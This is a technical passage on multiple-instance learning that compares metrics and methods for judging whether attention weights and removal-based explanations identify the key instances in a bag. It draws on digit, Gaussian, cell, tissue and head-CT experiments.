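*Average precision* gives more credit for getting the top of the ranking right. It is the mean of the precision at each key instance, where precision is the share of key instances among the instances ranked up to and including that one. In the example, the precision is 1/1 at the first key instance and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

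IAUC and average precision can disagree. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a bag of five sevens, one network ranked the two key images first and fourth, and another ranked them second and third. Both networks ranked the key image higher in four of the six pairs of a key and a non-key image, so both have an IAUC of 0.67. The average precision is 0.75 for the first ranking and 0.58 for the second. The gap can be much wider in large bags. If the two key instances in a bag of 250 are ranked 11th and 12th, a pathologist who looked only at the ten highest-scoring patches would see neither of them, yet the IAUC is 0.96, while the average precision is 0.13.

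Early and colleagues use a metric from the evaluation of search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain, or *NDCG@n*. It considers only the first n places and gives less weight to each successive place:

NDCG@n = (1/IDCG) × Σ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1), with i running from 1 to n

IDCG = Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), over the same places

Here rel(i) is 1 if the instance in place i supports the class, −1 if it counts against the class and 0 if it is irrelevant. IDCG is the sum for a perfect ranking, provided that n is the number of supporting instances. In the example, n is 2. The first place contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while a perfect ranking would total 1 + 0.63, so NDCG@2 is 1/1.63, or 0.61. The instance in third place is a key instance, but it adds nothing to the score because only the first two places count. If the instance in second place counted against the class instead of being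 irrelevant, NDCG@2 would drop to 0.23.

NDCG@n penalises opposing evidence at the top of the ranking but doesn't measure whether that evidence is at the bottom. Hense and colleagues wanted a metric that covers both ends, because their ground truth consists of evidence scores of 1, 0 or −1. Their *AUPRC-2* is the average of two areas under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. One area measures whether the instances with positive evidence have the highest scores, and the other whether those with negative evidence have the lowest. Suppose the fifth instance in the example counts against the class. The average precision for positive evidence is still 0.83. The negative instance is second from the bottom, so the average precision for negative evidence is 0.5, and AUPRC-2 is 0.67.

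None of these metrics needs a threshold. Accuracy does, and no good cutoff exists for explanation scores. With a cutoff of 0.5, the example has an accuracy of 4/6 but identifies neither key instance. A cutoff of 0.2 identifies one key instance and one false one, also for an accuracy of 4/6, while 0.12 identifies both key instances and gives 5/6. A cutoff that is right for one bag can also be wrong for the next. If every instance in the example appeared twice, the attention weights would halve and the ranking would stay the same, but a cutoff of 0.12 would miss both copies of the third instance. Xu and colleagues give this dependence on bag size as one reason for choosing metrics without thresholds. Accuracy is even less informative when the witness rate is low. At 8%, as in four-class MNIST-Bags, a method that marks nothing as important is 92% accurate.

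The metrics differ in what a random ranking would earn, so their values aren't comparable with one another.

| Metric, for the bag of six | Grade | Average grade of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IAUC | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| NDCG@2 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| AUPRC-2, if the fifth instance has negative evidence | 0.67 | 0.47 |

A random ranking always has an expected IAUC of 0.5. Its expected NDCG@n equals the witness rate if no instance counts against the class. Its expected average precision approaches the witness rate in large bags but can be well above it in small ones. For example, in a bag of 30 instances with a single key instance, the witness rate is 3%, but the expected average precision is 13%.

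The chance level of a metric also varies from task to task. With random scores, Hense and colleagues measured an AUPRC-2 of 0.31 on the four-class digit bags, and 0.42 and 0.54 on two other digit tasks with different label rules. A result of 0.53 would be well above chance on the first task and slightly below it on the last, so published results on these metrics are hard to interpret without the random baseline.

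### Testing without instance labels

Most real bags come without instance labels, so none of these metrics applies to them. A *perturbation test* uses the network's output instead. It removes instances from the bag one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each removal. If the explanation correctly identifies what the network relies on, the output for the predicted class should fall early.

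Bags suit this procedure better than most inputs do, because bag networks accept any number of instances and the tester can leave some out. With a network that expects an image of fixed size, the tester has to replace any pixels they remove with something else.

Early and colleagues measure the fall with the *AOPC*, the area over the perturbation curve. Let F(X) be the network's output for the class on the full bag X of k instances, and F(X⁽ⁱ⁾) its output after the removal of the top i. Then

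AOPC = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ [F(X) − F(X⁽ⁱ⁾)], with i running from 1 to k − 1

To correct for chance, they calculate the same quantity for ten random orders and subtract the average. They call the result AOPC-R, and its expected value for a random ranking is zero.

Suppose, again for the bag of six, that a network has learned the standard rule perfectly, so its output is 1 as long as at least one key instance remains and 0 after that. The explanation ranks the key instances first and third. The output stays at 1 after the first two removals and is 0 after the next three, which gives an AOPC of 3/5. A ranking with both key instances at the top would score 4/5, and a random one would score 0.27 on average. The explanation's AOPC-R is therefore 0.33, out of a possible 0.53.

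Now suppose another network relies entirely on the first instance and ignores the third, perhaps because its digit is badly written. This network still classifies the full bag correctly, but its output drops to 0 when the first instance is removed. The same explanation now has an AOPC of 1, the highest possible value. Another explanation that ranks the third instance first and the first instance second has a perfect IAUC of 1, but an AOPC of 4/5 on this network. The two tests rank the two explanations in opposite orders because the perturbation test measures *faithfulness*, or how well the scores reflect what the trained network uses, rather than agreement with the label rule.

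Hense and colleagues measure how much output remains as patches are removed, instead of how much is lost. Their score, *AUPC*, is the area under the perturbation curve, and lower values are better. They applied it to correctly classified tissue slides, which had about 10,000 patches on average. Removing patches in random order gave average AUPCs between 0.84 and 1.00, depending on the data and the network. The output therefore changed little for most of the procedure, presumably because many patches support the same prediction. As with AUPRC-2, the chance score is not fixed, so an AUPC is hard to interpret without the chance score for comparison.

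The label-based metric NDCG@n gives more weight to the first few places in the ranking, whereas the perturbation metric AOPC-R weights every removal equally. Early and colleagues use this difference to explain why one of their methods clearly led on NDCG@n in the four-class digit bags but only tied with others on AOPC-R.

Testing an explanation without labels takes more computing time. For a bag of 264 patches, testing one explanation method on one class requires almost 2,900 runs of the network to cover the explanation's own order and the ten random ones. Early and colleagues found this infeasible for CRC. The results also vary slightly each time the test is repeated, because the baseline uses random orders, while the label-based metrics always give the same grade for the same scores.

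Another problem is that the later steps use bags much smaller than those in training. A network trained on bags of about 30 digits has to classify bags of ten, then five, then one. The label rule still determines the correct label for these bags, but the network wasn't trained on them, so part of the fall in its output may be due to the size of the bag rather than the loss of a particular instance.

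## Attention weights under test

People who apply attention pooling to real tissue have no instance labels, so they choose the network that classifies bags best and read its attention weights as an explanation. Haab and colleagues imitated this in their experiment by choosing networks by bag accuracy alone.

### Five hundred networks for each problem

A network has settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers in the encoder or the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A complete choice of settings is a *configuration*. Haab and colleagues tried every configuration in a grid for each of the nine problems. Their lists of values give 1,296 configurations for the Gaussian data, 320 for the digits and 432 for the cells. They trained each configuration five times from different random starting values and ranked the results by validation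 accuracy, the share of bags labelled correctly in a set not used for training.

For the main test, Haab and colleagues trained the five best configurations for each problem another 100 times apiece, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values. This produced 500 networks per problem and 4,500 in total. For each network, they calculated the IAUC of the attention weights in the positive bags of a separate test set. They called a configuration "bad" if at least 10% of its runs had an IAUC below 0.65.

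| Data | Rule | Mean IAUC | Bad configurations | Correlation of IAUC with accuracy | Largest spread among accurate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | standard | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | none possible | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Digits | standard | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
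| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Cells | standard | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | none possible | 0.62 |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Every mean is above the chance level of 0.5, so the weights contain information about the key instances, but they are well short of perfect. Under the standard rule, the mean for the Gaussian data is about 60% of the way from chance to the ceiling of 0.92, and the mean for the digits is about 60% of the way from chance to 1.

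The label rule made a large difference. Only 2 of the 15 configurations for the standard rule were bad, compared with 20 of the 30 for AND and XOR. The AND results are hard to interpret, because a positive AND bag contains two types of key instance and the IAUC combines them. If threes and nines are equally common, a network that gives threes the highest weights and nines the same weights as irrelevant digits has an IAUC of 0.75. If it instead gives nines the lowest weights, its IAUC is 0.5, the same as for random weights, even though its weights perfectly separate threes, nines and irrelevant digits. Haab and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two types of key instance, so it's unclear how much of the low AND score comes from networks that favoured only one of them.

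They also plotted the weights of a good and a bad network. The good network gave roughly constant weights to the unimportant instances. Among the positive instances, its weights rose steeply with distance from the boundary between the types, so a positive instance close to the boundary could still get a low weight. The bad network gave nearly equal weights to most of the data and higher weights to a small minority, which sometimes included instances that were not positive.

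### Accuracy is a poor guide

Haab and colleagues call these cases "silent failures" because the network's predictions do not reveal them. If less accurate networks had worse weights, a user could discard those networks. Only the Gaussian AND and XOR problems showed much of this pattern, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.65 between validation accuracy and IAUC. The other measurable correlations were 0.12 or less. In two of the standard problems, every network had 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy could not identify the failures.

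The last column shows how much IAUC varied among the best classifiers, the ones a user would keep. For each configuration, Haab and colleagues took the tenth of the runs with the highest validation accuracy and subtracted their lowest IAUC from their highest. The difference was 0.83 in one digit XOR configuration. Since an IAUC cannot exceed 1, the lowest in that group was at most 0.17. The weights in that network were informative but reversed, with a random key instance weighted below a random irrelevant one in at least 83% of cases.

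Another configuration for the same problem had a spread of only 0.06, so some settings are much safer than others, but a user without instance labels cannot tell which. On the cell data, even the most stable configurations had spreads between 0.23 and 0.27.

### Cleaner data, more failures

Later in 2022, Haab and colleagues presented a second version of the study at a NeurIPS workshop. They reduced the standard deviation of the Gaussian data from 1 to 0.5, which raises the ceiling on the IAUC under the standard rule from 0.92 to more than 0.99. They also searched different, smaller hyperparameter grids with a single learning rate.

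Most of the averages rose. Under the standard rule, the mean IAUC went from 0.75 to 0.84 on the Gaussian data and from 0.80 to 0.91 on the digits. The digit AND problem stayed at 0.69, and this time all five of its configurations were bad. The link with accuracy was again weak, and the spreads were again large, though for different problems. The largest spread was now 0.77, for Gaussian XOR, while the largest for digit XOR fell from 0.83 to 0.16. The digit images were the same as before, so the change for digit XOR presumably comes from the choice of configurations.

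On the Gaussian data with the standard rule, the share of networks with a poor IAUC rose from 5.3% to 18.0%, even though the instance types had become easier to tell apart. Of the 500 networks, 491 had a validation accuracy above 0.9. About half of these 491 had an IAUC above 0.9, but roughly one in eight had an IAUC below 0.6. The grids changed along with the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cleaner data. It does show that attention can fail even when the instances are not hard to recognise.

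### How a network gets the label right with the wrong weights

A network can classify the Gaussian bags with equal attention weights, and weights that favour the wrong instances can also be enough, as the following example shows. A bag under the standard rule has 250 instances, of which 125 are key, and a perfect encoder turns each key instance into 1 and every other instance into 0. The pooled value z is then the total weight on the key instances. The table compares three networks that differ only in their attention weights.

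| Attention weights | Weight of a key instance | Weight of another instance | Pooled value, positive bag | Pooled value, negative bag | IAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Favour key instances 9 to 1 | 0.0072 | 0.0008 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Favour the others 9 to 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0072 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A negative bag contains only zeros, so it pools to 0 whatever the weights are. A classifier that labels a bag positive when z is above 0.05 therefore has 100% accuracy with all three sets of weights, even though their IAUCs are the middle, highest and lowest possible values, respectively.

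The attention formula can produce the reversed weights as easily as the correct ones. With a single hidden unit, the raw score of an instance is w · tanh(Vh). If V is 1 and w is about 2.9, a key instance has a raw score of about 2.2 and the others have 0. Exponentiating these scores gives 9 and 1. Changing the sign of w gives 1/9 and 1, so the sign of one parameter determines whether the IAUC is 1 or 0. A larger attention layer does not seem to prevent such errors. In the workshop version, Haab and colleagues tried ten sizes from 1 to 50 hidden units and saw only slight differences in IAUC. On the Gaussian data, a single unit did best.

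Training pushes the weights in the right direction to some extent. Moving weight towards the key instances raises z in a positive bag and makes the network more confident in the correct label, which may be why most runs turn out well. But the network can become just as confident by making the classifier steeper around its cutoff. Once it labels all the training bags correctly and with near certainty, there is almost nothing to gain from moving the weights. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which uses multiple-instance learning to score the steps of a chain of reasoning from its outcome, makes the same point in general terms, stating that the standard rule does not directly constrain attention weights, which can lead to degenerate solutions.

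The example depends on a high witness rate. With only one key instance in the bag of 250, the network with reversed weights would produce a pooled value of just 0.0004. A little noise in the encodings would hide that value, so the network would start making mistakes and training would tend to correct the weights. Attention should therefore get worse as the witness rate rises.

Two experiments have tested this, with different results. Baručić and Kybic (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, raised the witness rate in steps by removing non-key instances from the positive bags of two image collections. One collection consists of group photographs that count as positive if they show anyone under twenty, and the other of tissue slides. As the witness rate rose, the standard attention network classified bags better and instances worse, as the example predicts. In the workshop version, however,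 Haab and colleagues varied the share of positive instances from 1% to 50% on Gaussian data and digits, and the IAUC hardly changed.

The two experiments may not have measured the same thing. Baručić and Kybic do not say whether they graded this network's attention weights or its bag classifier's output on single instances. Haab and colleagues used one configuration for each kind of data, although their main experiment shows how much configurations can differ. A high witness rate can lead to misplaced attention, but these results do not establish how often it does.

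### Averaging the weights of many networks

Haab and colleagues propose *ensembling* as a remedy. The user trains several networks, computes each network's attention weights for the same bag, and averages them instance by instance. The averaged weights still add up to 1. The networks can be repeated runs of one configuration or come from several of the best configurations. The table gives the share of poor explanations (IAUC of 0.65 or less) in the first version of the study.

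| Data | Rule | One network | 20 networks, one configuration | 20 networks, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | standard | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian | AND | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian | XOR | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | standard | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | AND | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | standard | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
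| Cells | XOR | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

In six of the nine problems, ensembling 20 networks of the same configuration removed every observed failure. Mixing configurations also removed the failures in the Gaussian standard problem, but some remained in the Gaussian and digit AND problems with either method. The single-configuration figures are averages over the five best configurations, and Haab and colleagues report that ensembling failed badly for some of these. A user without instance labels cannot recognise those configurations, so mixing several is safer.

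Averaging attention weights across networks tends to remove the errors of a minority. A network with equal weights does no harm, because averaging them with informative weights leaves the ranking unchanged. A reversed network, however, can cancel out a correct one. If one network favours the key instances 9 to 1 and another favours the other instances 9 to 1, their average is equal weights. If two networks are correct and one is reversed, the average still favours the key instances, by 19 to 11. The drop from 42.3% to zero for Gaussian XOR fits this pattern, as do the failures that remain for Gaussian AND, where more than two thirds of the single networks were poor.

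Haab and colleagues suspect that ensembling sometimes fails because the attention weights differ too much between networks. They suggest that majority voting might work better, because it would mark an instance as important only if a clear majority of the networks gave it a high weight. But ensembling might also fail because most of the networks give low weights to the same type of key instance, in which case voting would repeat the error. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations. Voting would also need a cutoff for deciding which of each network's weights count as high.

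Ensembling did better in the workshop version. For Gaussian AND, the share of poor explanations fell from 40.0% with one network to 7.3% with 20 networks of one configuration, and to zero with networks of several configurations. With mixed configurations, poor explanations remained only in the cell AND problem, where their share fell from 16.7% to 2.7%.

Averaging the attention weights requires training 20 networks, and the averaged weights no longer describe how any one of those networks classified the bag. This should concern a doctor who wants to know why a particular network made a diagnosis, though it may not matter to a biologist looking for cells worth studying.

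### Attention to slices of a head scan

Experiments on constructed bags do not show whether the same failures occur in practice. Researchers can check this on a large collection of head CT scans from a 2019 radiology competition. Each scan is a stack of 20 to 60 images, called slices, and every slice that shows bleeding is labeled. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) treated each of 21,744 scans as a bag of slices. They used a fixed image encoder and trained only the pooling and the classifier.

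Attention pooling classified the scans with an AUROC of 0.919, and a plain mean reached 0.920. As in the first two rows of the three-weightings table, informative weights made no difference to the labels. When Harvey and colleagues used the attention weights to predict which slices showed bleeding, the AUROC was 0.736, which is above chance and close to what Haab and colleagues found on their constructed bags.

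They also tried a baseline that ignores the images. It weights the slices along a bell curve that peaks at the centre of the stack, because bleeding tends to appear near the middle. This baseline scored 0.850, higher than any of the three trained attention methods. A score of 0.736 is therefore no evidence of a useful explanation on this data, although the trained weights may still have depended on the images. Constructed bags avoid this problem because their instances are in random order, so a rule based on position would score 0.5.

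Harvey and colleagues suggest that the plain mean does so well because a bleed covers 12 neighbouring slices on average, which leaves many places to find it. They studied such cases using artificial scans in which 12 slices in a row carry a faint signal in one of 768 features. Two more elaborate attention methods, which take account of the other slices in the scan, hardly improved on the mean even with 10,000 scans. All the methods stayed at least 0.04 below the best AUROC achievable on this data. The scans therefore contained usable information that the methods missed, but learning where to put the weights was not an easy way to extract it.

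### Training the weights to find key instances

Researchers still rely on attention weights to find instances. For example, *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) describes an instance's attention value as a proxy for its hidden label. Doubts about this use predate the study by Haab and colleagues. *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) observed that attention networks were limited in detecting key instances. It proposed leaving the trained network unchanged, adjusting the bag to fit it, and recalculating the instance predictions from the adjusted bag. Most recent proposals change the training instead.

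Baručić and Kybic keep the attention network unchanged but also train its bag classifier to classify single instances. This requires instance labels, so they make provisional ones. Every instance in a negative bag is labelled negative, following the standard rule. In a positive bag, they divide each attention weight by the largest in the bag, so the instance with the most weight gets the label 1 and the rest get values between 0 and 1. The second task starts with a factor of 0.001 in the training objective. The factor doubles after every pass through the data until it reaches 1, by which time the attention weights should have become more reliable.

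On bags of about 100 digits with nines as the positive class, the instance AUROC rose from 96.2% for the ordinary attention network to 97.7% for the new method, and both networks classified the bags perfectly. On the group photographs, the AUROC rose from 76.5% to 77.4%. The standard error over five runs fell from 0.88 to 0.16 percentage points on the digits but did not fall on the photographs. A simpler network that scores each instance separately and then combines the scores did slightly better than the new method at the instance level on both collections.

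These results are weaker evidence about attention than they seem. The method stops the second task from changing the attention weights through the provisional labels, because the network could otherwise make the task easier by altering its own targets. The second task therefore trains an instance classifier and affects attention only indirectly, through the shared encoder. If the attention weights are reversed, the provisional labels will also be wrong. Baručić and Kybic acknowledge that their method depends on how well attention identifies the key instances.

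Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, act on the attention weights directly. They add a second attention layer that receives the same encodings and passes its result to the same classifier. The training objective has three parts:

1. The first layer's weights should lead to the correct label.
2. The second layer's weights should give less support to that label.
3. The raw scores of the two layers should stay close together.

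The two layers can satisfy the last two demands together only if they differ on instances that matter for the prediction. This condition still influences the weights somewhat after the network has learned to classify the bags. But it rewards the first layer for giving supporting instances more weight than the second layer does, without requiring that those instances get most of the weight.

Chraki and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of digit bags, with ten runs each. In *Adjacent Pairs*, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, such as a two and a three. The method raised the area under the precision-recall curve for supporting instances from 76.9% with ordinary attention to 85.7%, compared with 54.2% for random weights. On four-class MNIST-Bags, both methods scored 86.8%, compared with 30.6% for random weights.

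The improvement on Adjacent Pairs came with a rise in the AUC of the bag predictions from 85.7% to 94.1%. On the four-class bags, where ordinary attention already had a bag AUC of 99.1%, the attention grade did not change. The new objective may therefore have helped mainly by producing a better classifier. A silent failure is a different problem, because the classifier is already good. The standard deviation between runs on Adjacent Pairs was 6.1 points with ordinary attention and 6.5 with the new method.

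*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier method by the same group, developed for tissue slides. The method also trains attention to make a measurable contribution to the prediction, but it compares the learned weights with random ones rather than with a second trained layer.

Two other approaches rely on assumptions about what good weights look like. *Sm* (2024) smooths the values of neighbouring instances because diseased tissue tends to form connected areas. On the head scans, Harvey and colleagues found that a version of this raised the slice AUROC from 0.736 to 0.831, still slightly below the baseline that ignores the images. Smoothing does not apply to a randomly ordered bag, where no instance has neighbours. *ASMIL* (2026) reports that the attention weights for the same slide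 kept changing from one pass through the training data to the next, and proposes a way to stabilise them. If this is common, an explanation may depend on when training stops as well as on the random seed.

None of these studies repeats the 100 runs per configuration that exposed the silent failures. *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (2025) trained networks from ten different seeds, but measured how well they classified slides, not their attention weights. The number of runs matters because some failures are rare. If 5.3% of networks fail, as in the first Gaussian experiment with the standard rule, ten runs have a 58% chance of including no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 55 runs.

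## Explaining by removing instances

Attention weights come from inside the network. Another way to explain a prediction is to change the bag, run the network again and see what happens to the output. This works with any network that classifies bags, including networks without an attention layer.

An explanation method can leave instances out of the bag, as a perturbation test does. An input of fixed size, however, needs a substitute for anything removed. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three usual substitutes: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the feature's overall distribution, and values drawn from its distribution given the other features. A fixed value is the simplest, but *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that it can create unrealistic inputs and therefore misleading importance values. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes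 the same problem on slides, where covering a patch with a solid colour adds something that isn't tissue.

### Keeping one instance or removing one

Write F(X) for the probability that a trained network gives to a class when its input is the bag X = {x₁, …, xₙ}. The three simplest methods of Early and colleagues give instance i these explanation scores:

*Single:* φᵢ = F({xᵢ})

*One Removed:* φᵢ = F(X) − F(X without xᵢ)

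*Combined:* φᵢ = ½ [F({xᵢ}) + F(X) − F(X without xᵢ)]

Removing an instance may raise the output for a class, so a One Removed score can be negative, which shows that the instance counts against that class. A Single score can't show this because it is a probability and is never negative.

One Removed works poorly when instances are redundant. Suppose nines are positive and a bag contains two nines, a four that looks a little like a nine, a seven and a one. The network gives the full bag a probability of 0.98 of being positive. The table shows invented outputs for a network that is nearly certain when a bag contains at least one nine.

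| Instance | Output with only this instance (Single) | Output without it | One Removed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Second nine | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Seven | 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both nines score close to zero because when either one is removed from the bag, the other keeps the output high. With scores this close to zero, small fluctuations determine the ranking, and here they put the four first. Single and Combined both rank the nines at the top.

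In a bag of two instances, Combined equals the Shapley value if the network gives an empty bag a probability of 0. In a larger bag, it measures only the effect of adding an instance first or last. It therefore gives zero to all four key digits in the earlier AND bag with two threes and two nines.

### Is a bag of one a fair test?

Single runs the network on bags of one instance, and the last steps of a perturbation test run it on bags of only a few. Bags this small are unlike any in the network's training data. For example, nearly all the four-class digit bags had between 26 and 34 digits.

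With attention pooling, the instance in a bag of one has a weight of 1, whatever its raw score. The pooled value z is therefore the instance's encoding, and the attention layer doesn't affect the result. This can help when attention weights are reversed. In the earlier example, where key instances have an encoding of 1 and all others 0, Single would rank every key instance above the others.

But the classifier's cutoff of 0.05 in that example suits averages over 250 instances. Suppose a badly written digit has an encoding of 0.1 instead of 0. In a full bag it adds less than 0.001 to z, too little to matter. Alone it gives a z of 0.1, which is above the cutoff, so the network classifies it as positive. One Removed avoids this problem because a bag of 249 is almost the same as a bag of 250.

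Results on tissue suggest that the problem is often tolerable. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, compared six explanation methods on ten histopathology datasets, whose slides typically have thousands of patches. They removed patches once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two output curves. Single consistently did better than attention, as did integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace the output back through the network. If the output for a lone patch were meaningless, it would be a poor predictor of what happens when patches are removed from a full slide. This evidence is indirect, though, because the last steps of the test also use very small bags.

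### Fitting a simple model to many subsets

To detect an instance interaction, one has to run the network on subsets between the two extremes. Early and colleagues adapted two general explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to do this for bags. Both methods run the network on many subsets S of the bag and fit a linear model to the outputs:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if instance i is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The coefficients minimise the weighted squared error

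Σ π(z) [F(S) − g(z)]²

and φᵢ becomes the explanation score of instance i. The weight π(z) says how much the fit to each subset matters. LIME bases it on the distance between the subset and the full bag. SHAP chooses it so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which puts the most weight on subsets that contain one instance or all but one. Early and colleagues tried each method with random subsets and with "guided" ones, which are the subsets with the largest weights.

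The fit can find contributions that Combined misses. For example, a bag from the four-class digit set with two eights, two nines and some irrelevant digits belongs to class 3, which requires both an eight and a nine. Suppose the network is perfect, every digit enters a subset with probability ½ and all subsets count equally. The coefficient of an eight is then the average change in the output when that eight joins a random subset. The output for class 3 rises from 0 to 1 if the other eight is absent (probability ½) and at least one nine is present (probability ¾), so the coefficient is 3/8. Each nine also gets 3/8 by symmetry, and irrelevant digits get zero. Combined would give every digit in this bag zero for class 3.

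Early and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP weight a subset only by its size. Removing ten irrelevant digits from a bag changes nothing, while removing one key digit may change the class. Their own method, *MILLI* (Multiple Instance Learning Local Interpretations), takes the contents of the subset into account:

1. Score every instance with Single and rank the instances from r = 0 for the highest score.
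2. Give each rank a probability p(r) of entering a subset.
3. Draw m subsets by tossing a biased coin for each instance, and run the network on each subset.
4. Fit the linear model, weighting each subset by the average p(r) of its members.

Two settings, α and β, determine the probabilities. When α is below ½, as it was on every dataset after tuning, the formula is

p(r) = 1 − α − (1 − 2α)(1 − r/n) exp(−βr), if β ≥ 0

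p(r) = α + (1 − 2α)(r/n) exp(−|β|(n − r)), if β < 0

In both cases p rises from α at the top of the ranking towards 1 − α at the bottom. A strongly negative β keeps p low for almost all ranks and so produces small subsets. For the four-class digit bags, the tuned values were α = 0.05 and β = 0.01. The digit that Single ranks first then appears in only 5% of the subsets, while a digit in the middle of the ranking appears in about 56%. Early and colleagues suggest that this bias towards low-ranked instances makes sense because a few subsets are enough to measure the large effect of a key instance, while the smaller effects of the other instances take more subsets to measure.

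### What the methods cost

For a bag of n instances, Single needs n runs of the network, One Removed needs n + 1, and Combined needs 2n + 1. LIME and SHAP need m runs, where m is the number of subsets, and MILLI needs n + m for each class. Early and colleagues used 150 subsets for the four-class digit bags and 1,000 for CRC, the colorectal cancer images. A CRC bag has 264 patches on average, so it takes 264 runs with Single, 529 with Combined, and 1,264 for each class with MILLI.

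The paper gives the computational complexity of the three simple methods as on the order of Cn for C classes, and that of MILLI as on the order of Cmn². MILLI's extra factors come from fitting a linear model with n unknowns to m subsets. More subsets improve the fit, but with diminishing returns.

Single and One Removed need the fewest runs, one per instance, but One Removed processes far more instances in each run. If the network encodes each instance separately, one can store the encodings and repeat only the pooling and classification. On a slide of 10,000 patches, Single then pools 10,000 encodings in total, one per run, while One Removed pools 9,999 per run, or about 100 million in total.

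### The comparison

Early and colleagues tested the methods on four types of network, each trained ten times. The first type pools the encodings by taking their mean or maximum, the second classifies each instance and then pools the results, and the third uses attention pooling. The fourth is a graph network, which passes information between the instances before pooling them. All but the first have a built-in explanation, such as the attention weights.

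The table gives averages over the network types. NDCG@n measures how well the ranking matches the instance labels, and AOPC-R is the perturbation test. SIVAL is the set of object photographs.

| Method | SIVAL, NDCG@n | Four-class digits, NDCG@n | CRC, NDCG@n | SIVAL, AOPC-R | Four-class digits, AOPC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0.705 | 0.630 | 0.740 | 0.098 | 0.069 |
| Single | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.823 | 0.261 | 0.146 |
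| One Removed | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.724 | 0.272 | 0.172 |
| Combined | 0.805 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| SHAP, random | 0.789 | 0.819 | 0.701 | 0.289 | 0.183 |
| SHAP, guided | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.282 | 0.186 |
| LIME, random | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.731 | 0.299 | 0.186 |
| LIME, guided | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.726 | 0.274 | 0.174 |
| MILLI | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.284 | 0.186 |

MILLI performs far better than the other methods on the four-class digits, where an eight and a nine together indicate a different class from either digit alone. The two methods that fit random subsets come next. Like MILLI, they run the network on many subsets that contain both digits. Single does worst of the removal methods because an eight alone is evidence for class 1 but not for or against class 3.

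The gap between 0.942 and the built-in average of 0.630 makes attention look worse than it was, because the graph network's built-in explanation scored 0.419 and lowered that average. Attention scored 0.750, compared with 0.917 for MILLI on the same network. Attention is also at a disadvantage on this data because it gives each digit a single weight for all four classes.

CRC follows the standard rule, so there are no interactions to find. Its witness rate is 27%, or about 72 key patches in an average bag, so removing one hardly changes the network's output. Sampling random halves of the bag doesn't help, because a random half of a positive image contains no key patch with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷². A perfect network would therefore classify every subset as positive, leaving no variation in the outputs to fit. Single avoids this problem by testing each patch on its own.

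MILLI's tuned settings for CRC also isolate the patches, but less well. Nearly every patch has a 0.008 probability of entering a subset, whatever its rank, so a subset has about two patches on average. If 27% of the patches are key, a subset with an irrelevant patch also contains a key one about 43% of the time. MILLI then has to estimate 264 coefficients from 1,000 runs on such subsets.

Guided SHAP is more elaborate than Combined but scores almost the same on both the digits and CRC, on average and for each type of network. This is probably because Guided SHAP starts with all the subsets of size 1 and size n − 1, which are the ones Combined uses. In a bag of 264 patches, these subsets make up more than half of the 1,000 that Guided SHAP uses.

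One Removed's CRC score on the graph network doesn't fit this account. It was 0.815, higher than Single's 0.786, while its scores on the other three network types were about 0.70. Both versions of LIME also did much better on the graph network than on the others, and Early and colleagues could not say why.

On SIVAL, all the removal methods scored within 0.03 of one another, so the choice between them hardly matters. Their outputs still helped show what the networks relied on. For example, MILLI showed that the network classifying photographs of a gold medal relied on the red ribbon and ignored the medal.

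Early and colleagues used a grid search to find the best-performing α and β for MILLI on each dataset. The simple methods have no settings, and LIME's settings followed a fixed rule. The tuning gave MILLI some advantage, although it still trailed on CRC.

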